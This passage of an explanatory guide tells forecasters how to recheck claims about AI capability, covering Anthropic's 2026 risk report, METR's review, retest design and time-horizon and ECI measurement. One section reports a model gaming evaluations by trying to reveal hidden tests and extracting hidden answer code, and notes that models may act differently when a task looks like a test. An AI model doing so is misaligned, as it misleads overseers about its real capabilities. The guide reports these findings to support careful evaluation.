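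Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. They must update it sooner if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's had five versions in 2026), so anyone relying on an interval should note the version and its date.

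Forecasters can also use the Google DeepMind approach. If you plan to recheck in six months and the horizon may double twice by then, a model with a quarter of the horizon that would change your forecast is close enough to watch.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report shows how quickly a careful assessment can go out of date, and how hard it can be to tell whether it is outdated or was wrong from the start.

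| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Anthropic's revised threshold for automated research takes effect |
| July 15 | As-of date of the risk report |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report |
| Mid-August to late October | METR examines internal data while Anthropic finishes training more models |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

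The publication date comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report was already 30 days old when it was published, the maximum the policy allows, and 113 days old when METR's review came out. At a four-month doubling time, 113 days is almost one doubling.

The disputed claim was that Anthropic's models had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. A model can meet that threshold in two ways. It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no one says has happened. Or AI progress can accelerate dramatically, which requires that:

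- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve this.

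The definition changed a week before the report's as-of date. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Anyone comparing its August judgment with an earlier one needs to check which definition applied.

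METR accepted the low estimate of catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that the July 15 models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." The August claim may therefore have been inaccurate when it was made, regardless of any models Anthropic trained later.

METR's central estimate of 1.9 times is just under the required doubling, and its interval includes values above and below two. METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, and its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't settle whether it has been crossed.

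Anthropic's published estimates had been rising. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's report, the company's documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. A forecaster who noticed this jump in a related measurement could have rechecked the August claim before METR did.

On the day of METR's review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models.

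So Anthropic did not concede that its August claim was wrong. The threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, and an expectation can change in three months even if the original judgment was reasonable. A forecaster should record the November statement as a new claim with its own as-of date, and note METR's doubt about July separately under the August claim.

Outside reviews also take time. METR published its review of the February risk report on May 8, and its review of the August report came 12 weeks after that report was published. With a new report due every three to six months, a review can arrive when the next report is nearly ready. Reviews may come faster now, because Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on models that cross the threshold, and it will ask reviewers to comment within 30 days.

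### Which claims to test first

A forecaster who applies these triggers will soon have more claims than they have time to recheck. The order of rechecking should depend on how much the forecast would change if the claim were no longer true, how old the claim is, and what the test would cost. The table ranks three claims from earlier sections as of December 2026.

| Claim | Age | Effect on the forecast | Cost of a recheck | Order |
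|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can handle software tasks of one to two hours (Field and colleagues) | At least 15 months | Large, if the forecast extends a time-horizon trend | Minutes to look up newer measurements, days to run new tests | First |
| Agents struggle with research judgment (OpenAI) | About a month | Largest, because judgment may be the last thing to hold back full automation | High, since experts have to set the problems and judge the answers | Second: prepare now, test on the next clearly better model |
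| Experienced developers take longer when they can use AI (Becker and colleagues) | More than a year and a half | Small, since newer evidence has mostly replaced it | Very high | Last |

The developer trial is the oldest result, but it does not rank first because METR has already tried to repeat it without getting a reliable answer, and few current forecasts depend on it. The claim about research judgment is almost new, so a test today would probably give the same answer. It still ranks second because a forecast of full automation could change by years if the claim stopped being true, and a good test takes time to design.

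When two claims seem equally important, a rough score can help decide which to recheck first. The score is the chance that the claim is out of date, multiplied by the number of months the forecast would move if it were, divided by the number of days the test would take. A claim that has a 50% chance of being out of date, would move the forecast by 12 months and takes two days to test scores 3. A claim that has a 90% chance, would move the forecast by one month and takes half a day scores 1.8. The inputs are guesses, so the difference between two scores should carry little weight unless it is much larger than this, such as tenfold.

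The easiest way to recheck a claim is to see whether someone else already has. Even that takes effort when the answer is in a long document. For example, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 186 pages in the August report, almost all of them new material. If a claim matters a great deal and nobody has the resources to test it, the forecast should give a wider range of dates until somebody tests it.

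## Testing a newer model on the same task

If nobody else has rechecked a claim, you can test a newer model yourself. The test has six steps:

1. Turn the reported limit into a set of tasks, and decide what counts as a pass before running any model.
2. Run the old model again, if the company still offers it.
3. Run the newer model with the old model's settings.
4. Run the newer model with the best elicitation you can manage.
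5. Ask people to grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
6. Record everything a later tester would need.

Suppose a researcher said in autumn 2025 that agents can't reproduce a published paper's results from its code. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests almost the same ability.

### The task and the pass mark

"Reproduce the results" could mean many things, so the tester has to say exactly what the agent must do. For example, the agent might get the paper's code and data, no human help, and eight hours to run the code and report every number in the main results table to within one percentage point. If the researcher named a paper on which agents failed, the test should include that paper and others. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set (*More compute, more capability*),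 so a test with only one task could easily give the wrong answer.

People who set the pass mark after seeing the output tend to choose one that confirms what they expected. If the work has no single right answer, you can list in advance the faults that would make it unusable. For example, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark in which a solution passes only if it has none of the faults that would make a project's maintainer reject it in review.

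It's also worth checking that the pass mark accepts work you know to be good. CORE-Bench's developers ran each paper's code by hand three times and accepted answers within a range based on the results. But when all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, and the automatic grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains.

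### Old settings and best elicitation

Rerunning the old model tests whether it ever had the reported limit. If it now passes, the original report may have been wrong, the tester may have been unlucky, or the company may have changed the model without renaming it. If the company has retired the model, you have to rely on the original results, and you can't be sure that your settings match the original tester's.

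The newer model then needs two sets of runs. The first uses the old settings, so only the model has changed and any difference beyond chance comes from the model. These runs alone could miss most of the progress, because somebody chose the settings for a different model. The second set uses the best elicitation and shows what people can get AI to do now, which is usually what a forecast needs. Without the first set, you couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better tools that would have helped the old model too.

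CORE-Bench shows how large that mistake can be. In late 2025 its developers tested Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold, and it scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The scores below come from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
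| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

A tester who kept the old scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was worse at reproducing papers. In fact, the newer model's best result was 27 points higher than the older model's. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 42% to 78%. The better result also cost less, at $87 instead of more than $150.

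The developers weren't sure why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### How much elicitation changes scores

Several experiments from 2026 change the elicitation while keeping the model fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault count as failures instead of being left out. GPT-5.5's scores moved by only four to six points. One scaffold had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the effect.

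On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. So testers can't assume they can safely spend less effort on elicitation as models improve.

The limit on how much text a model may process can matter even more. AISI tested models on cybersecurity tasks and estimated the length of task that the best ones complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about two hours to about 14. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert around 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

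AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and can use billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a reported failure on a long task may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. One remedy is to raise the limit until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when your money runs out, it is a lower bound.

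More tokens don't always help, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token limit. Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed too. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark on finding security flaws, the model GLM-5.1 got feedback along the way and succeeded in 25.0% of trials at low effort and 38.3% at high effort. Without feedback, medium effort did no better than low. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that higher effort always made the model write more, but its accuracy on coding tasks was only loosely related to effort.

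Testers can't try every setting, so they should say how long they spent trying. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. A forecaster with one day should probably start with the model developer's own scaffold, the highest reasoning effort and a generous token limit.

It is best to choose the settings on practice tasks and then use the best ones on the real tasks, because otherwise luck can look like good elicitation. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20% whatever the settings, and you run it ten times with each of three settings. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one setting will score 4 out of 10 or better, and you would report that one as the best.

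The older and newer models should have the same token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing model generations over a wide range of matched limits, because newer models usually gain more from large limits. A comparison at one small limit can hide much of the difference.

### How many attempts

As noted earlier, ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. By the same 5% standard, 30 failures in a row are consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. So the meaning of "it failed every time we tried" depends on the number of tries.

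If the newer model succeeds more often than the old one, the difference could still be due to chance. Suppose the old model passes 0 of 10 attempts and the new one passes 4 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. In that case, the four successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts. There are 4,845 ways to place them, and in 210 of those, or 4.3%, all four belong to the new model. In another 4.3%, all four belong to the old model, which would be just as uneven. Adding the two gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, or roughly one in 11.

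With 5 of 10, the p-value falls from 0.09 to about 0.03. Researchers usually treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance. A single extra success can move a result across that threshold, which is a good reason not to take it too seriously. A p-value of 0.09 is still some evidence of improvement, though it doesn't mean there is a 9% probability that the models are equally good.

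The p-value reflects only the uncertainty about whether the newer model is better than the old one, which might have succeeded on its eleventh try. If the claim was that AI cannot do the task at all, four genuine successes refute it, whatever the p-value. After 4 successes in 10 tries, the newer model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Small tests often miss real progress. If the old model always fails and the new one has a true success rate of 50%, the new one will succeed in at least 5 of 10 attempts only about 62% of the time. With 30 attempts each, 6 successes against none are enough for a p-value of about 0.02. Detecting smaller improvements takes even more attempts. The *SWE-Test* result used 60 trials at each level of effort, and the difference between 25.0% and 38.3% still has a p-value of about 0.17.

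These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One attempt at each of ten papers is therefore better evidence about reproducing papers in general than ten attempts at one paper. Starace made three attempts at every question and allowed for this correlation by treating the three as a block when estimating the uncertainty.

### Doing it once and doing it reliably

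Many reported limits are claims that models can't do something reliably, and a few successes don't refute such a claim. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between occasional and reliable success by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, those five averaged 86%. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Some of the other models did much worse, and the largest gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

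Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Most of the wrong answers also involved interpreting images. The exact figures therefore may not apply to AI research, but occasional errors also matter in long research projects. An agent that does each of 20 steps correctly 97% of the time will finish only about 54% of projects correctly, if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result.

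Showing that a model is reliable takes many attempts. Ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, just as ten failures are with a success rate that high. You need 29 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, and 59 in a row for at least 95% of the time.

The right standard depends on the work. If someone can check the result easily, as with code that has good tests, one success in several tries may be enough. An agent that launches expensive training runs overnight with nobody watching has to get them right nearly every time.

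### Faulty grading and prior exposure

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking engineers to remove flawed problems from an earlier benchmark, and companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and recommended that others stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the reasons.

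One reason was that the tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a person. In one case the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

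That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the best model failed about 19% of the problems. Faulty tests could account for a large part of what looked like a limit on the models' ability.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which companies use for training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the project's later release notes.

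Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, while prior exposure to the task makes it look more capable. Exposure is the bigger danger when retesting to measure progress, because the newer model has usually trained on more recent data. That data may include the task and its answer if the original report printed them.

The simplest protection is to write new tasks of the same kind and run both models on them. You can also reword old ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, cut the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 points, and by nearly 20 points in law and ethics. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new wording was harder to understand, so it helps to give the old model the reworded version too.

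Grading errors often go unnoticed until a model is good enough to run into them. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%, and few people had reason to study the remaining failures. After Opus 4.5 reached 78%, the benchmark's developers checked its failures by hand. They changed the grade on eight tasks and dropped one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes another clue to grading errors, which was that Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in exactly the same way at all five levels of reasoning effort. This led the researchers to two defects in their grading program.

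### Models that game the score

A model can also pass a task without doing the work. While evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) caught it trying to reveal one task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. For most forecasts, how a tester scores such attempts would matter more than which model they test.

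Automatic scores can't reveal whether a model cheated, so somebody has to read the transcripts, starting with the successes. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so it is worth stating in the prompt what is off limits and publishing the score under both rules. Technical barriers help too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human fix.

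Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, so a task that looks like ordinary work gives more trustworthy results.

### Grading blind, with people for comparison

Graders may expect better work if they know it came from a newer model, so you can remove the model names and put all the outputs in random order. Mixing in some work by people also helps you check how strict the graders are and whether the pass mark is realistic.

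METR (2026), published in March, did this well. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They would have accepted only 68% of the human ones. A model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time was therefore doing half as well as people, although someone who saw only the 34% might think that two-thirds of its work was no good.

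Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. METR does not present this as a lasting limit. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers, as a human programmer would. Better prompts could probably have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes.

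To show that people are better than AI, a test must give them the same information, time and scoring as the model. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked people to predict 100 advances in AI research, using the same packets of evidence GPT-4o received. Some of the events had already happened, so participants skipped any they recognized. They answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o.

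The comparison is careful, but the model was two years old when the paper came out in May 2026, so the result is worth retesting. The human half of the experiment is already done. Someone would only have to run a newer model on the same packets, after checking that its training data ended before the events.

### What to record

The record should cover the items in the reporting checklist, along with the tasks, the pass mark, the full transcripts, the graders' decisions and any runs you left out. Epoch AI's page is a good example. It describes the prompt, the tools and the token limits, and explains why Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 problems. A log lists each change to the setup and whether Epoch expected it to affect scores.

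The log is useful because a change in setup can change scores even when the models stay the same. On February 12, 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models, and its main graph now leaves out the older results by default. Someone who compared a January score with a March score without reading the log could have mistaken the upgrade for progress in AI.

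Recording where the test departed from the plan is just as important. Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to save money, and completed only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. Because the paper reports both departures, a later tester knows that the scores may understate what the models could do with reasoning on.

### Four verdicts

A retest can end in one of four verdicts.

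| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Overturned | The newer model meets the original pass mark on most of several tasks, at least some of them new. People have checked the successes, and the transcripts show no gaming. If the claim was about reliability, the model also succeeds about as often as the claim demands, over enough attempts to rule out luck. |
| Partly overturned | The newer model has genuine successes, but only on some kinds of task, only with human help, or too rarely to rely on. |
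| Still holds | The newer model fails with the best elicitation as well as the old settings, over enough attempts to rule out a success rate that would matter. A person or a known solution passes the same test, and someone has checked the failures for grading errors. |
| Cannot be tested from outside | The test needs something outsiders don't have, such as an unreleased model, a company's private code or the computing power for a full-scale training run. |

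An overturned claim may have been true when the speaker made it. If the old model fails and the newer one passes with the same settings, the likely reason is that models have improved. If the old model also passes once it has better tools, the report probably understated what that model could do. If you can no longer run the old model, you can still show that the claim is false of current models, but you can't say for certain why the result changed.

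The number of attempts needed for a "still holds" verdict should depend on what success rate would matter to the forecast. Ten straight failures are enough if only a success rate above about a quarter would matter. If a 10% success rate would already be useful, because software can pick out the good attempts, it takes about 30 straight failures. The verdict applies only to the models tested, so it needs its own as-of date and a date for the next recheck.

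The last verdict is for claims that outsiders cannot test. A test being expensive is not enough to justify it. For example, a claim that agents can't debug a company's training code depends on code that only the company has. An outsider can try a similar public project, but success there would not show that agents could handle the company's code. The record should include what access would settle the question and the latest figures from the company or its independent reviewers.

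## Tracking capability over time with repeated measurements

A retest shows whether a limit still holds on one date. Forecasting also requires knowing how quickly such limits disappear, which you can only learn by repeating the same measurement on successive models. The best-known series of such measurements are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026, AI companies also began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does.

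### How METR computes a time horizon

METR needed one scale for models as different as GPT-2, which could barely finish a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No single test suits both, so METR's 2025 study combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set had 66 tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another was RE-Bench, where most experts can make progress if they have eight hours. METR put all the tasks on the same scale by using the time people need to do them.

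The calculation has five steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where nobody has done a task, METR estimates the time.
2. The model attempts the tasks, usually several times each.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. It uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
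4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t*/*H*))). Here *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 would have these chances of success:

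| Length of task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so *b* × log₂(*H*/*t*) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by *b*, which is 0.7, gives about 1.98 for log₂(*H*/*t*). The 80% horizon is therefore four hours halved almost twice, or about one hour.

Real curves can be much flatter than this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced model in March 2026 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. That model was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR had put at about 12 hours. The drop from 12 hours to 1 hour and 10 minutes is about 3.4 halvings, which implies a slope of only 0.4. So a model with a headline figure of 12 hours would still fail about one in five tasks that take a person little more than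 an hour.

The next table shows why METR fits its trend line to many models. The last two horizons are METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 and the working week that Faisal reports from METR's November update. The others come from the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
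| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 4.0 months |

Comparing only two models could give a doubling time for AI time horizons anywhere from three months to more than six. Fits to all the recent models agree more closely. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* reanalyzed METR's data on 18 frontier models with other kinds of curve and still found a doubling time of roughly four months, with 111 to 121 days for the 80% horizon. METR's 2025 study had found about seven months over the preceding six years, so the pace has risen.

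METR's measurements alone aren't enough to determine whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the same data. All four matched the data about equally well, both in calibration and on a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differed greatly. According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Until someone settles that dispute, the 50% figures are safer to track.

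### Long tasks and wide error ranges

METR's first set of tasks had only 14 that would take people eight hours or more. Version 1.1, from January 2026, raised that to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. New tasks can change an old model's score. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the three-hour figure in the table above probably comes from the newer version. Comparing horizons from different versions can mix the effect of new tasks with real progress. The safest comparison uses scores that METR has recalculated for all the models on one version.

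Even 31 long tasks are too few to measure a strong model's time horizon precisely. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so a handful of the longest ones determine the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, that length is beyond anything METR tested, so the horizon is an extrapolation and the test is saturated.

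Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. If METR paid three people to do each of ten 40-hour tasks at $150 an hour, the rate in its first developer trial, it would cost $180,000, and ten tasks would still be a small sample. Week-long projects that a program can grade are also hard to find, because most real projects of that length involve choices that people disagree about.

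Longer tasks also make the human comparison harder. METR times people who are new to the project, which may matter little for a ten-minute puzzle. But someone who already knows the code might need only a day or two for a project that takes a newcomer a week. This could explain part of the gap between METR's 40 hours and the roughly two hours in OpenAI's everyday work.

How testers treat cheating can change the answer more than any of this, as METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

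The UK's AISI provides another check on the trend by measuring the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete without help. That length used to double every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. The speed-up in METR's data is therefore not limited to its software tasks, although both kinds of task have answers that a program can check.

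### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. The ECI combines many of them using item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI uses a large table of results to jointly estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

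In its simplest form, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the sharpness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one has a difficulty of 155, both with a sharpness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the easy one and 38% on the hard one. If a newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 62%, its capability must be about 160, so you can compare it with the older model without giving it the easy test. In practice, Epoch AI has to estimate the difficulties and capabilities together, which is possible because many models have taken more than one test.

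The formula depends only on differences, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. The easiest way to read a gap is as time. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at about 14 points a year, so a seven-point gap is about half a year of progress.

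Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an error range from 151.5 to 158.4. With error ranges about this wide, a two-point lead is probably noise.

A single score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. Gringras and Salahshoor give Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5. But METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours, compared with two to three for GPT-5. A forecaster who followed only the ECI would have seen no progress between the two models, although Opus 4.5 was much better at the long software tasks that matter most for AI research. The index also omits abilities that none of its benchmarks test, such as choosing which experiment to run.

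Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the two years before its analysis as over the two years before that. It dates the change to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Growth in the time horizon also sped up that year, but by 40% rather than 90%, and the change came in October. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the two using the logarithm of the time horizon, because steady doubling then becomes a straight line like the one for the index.

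The agreement between the two series is evidence of a speed-up, but weaker evidence than it looks. Both consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most. Both series would have sped up even if models had improved faster on these tasks and at the old pace on everything else.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which puts internal and public benchmarks on one scale and includes models that outsiders can't use. A model can get a score without being run on every benchmark, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. METR's November assessment relied on Anthropic's version for its main public estimate.

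During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR interviewed about 15 employees on an agreed list of subjects that left out the most sensitive ones. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also saw unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount, records of which employees contributed which gains, the amount of code that staff wrote and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

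The main estimate compares two slopes. If scores had risen by 14 points a year before October 2025 and by 26.6 points a year afterward, the speed-up would be 26.6 / 14 = 1.9. That matches METR's main result. Its 95% confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data, and other choices move the answer further:

| What the estimate uses | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
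| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models as well | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all the evidence it saw | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The drop to 1.4 deserves the most attention. It may be because Anthropic was behind its competitors early in the period and then caught up, which would make its own line steeper than the industry's. Infobae reports that METR thought Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low. If so, some of the 1.9 comes from a slow start. But almost all of the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls after the date when Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up, so Anthropic's faster pace would come on top of an earlier acceleration.

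METR says its estimate could also be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. METR's staff did not all agree, and "about twice" is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

METR found it harder to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It says it is confident that the main alternative explanation, faster growth in Anthropic's computing power, did not cause the acceleration. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though METR had little faith in the surveys. It tentatively guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

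Under that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be making the company about 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9 times.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by contributing entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

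### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public, and let METR disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's findings did depend on the removed material. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

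Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government or parliament that can read them in confidence.

On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the chair of a UK House of Commons committee that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but won't share the unredacted report. Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out sharing a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the same material.

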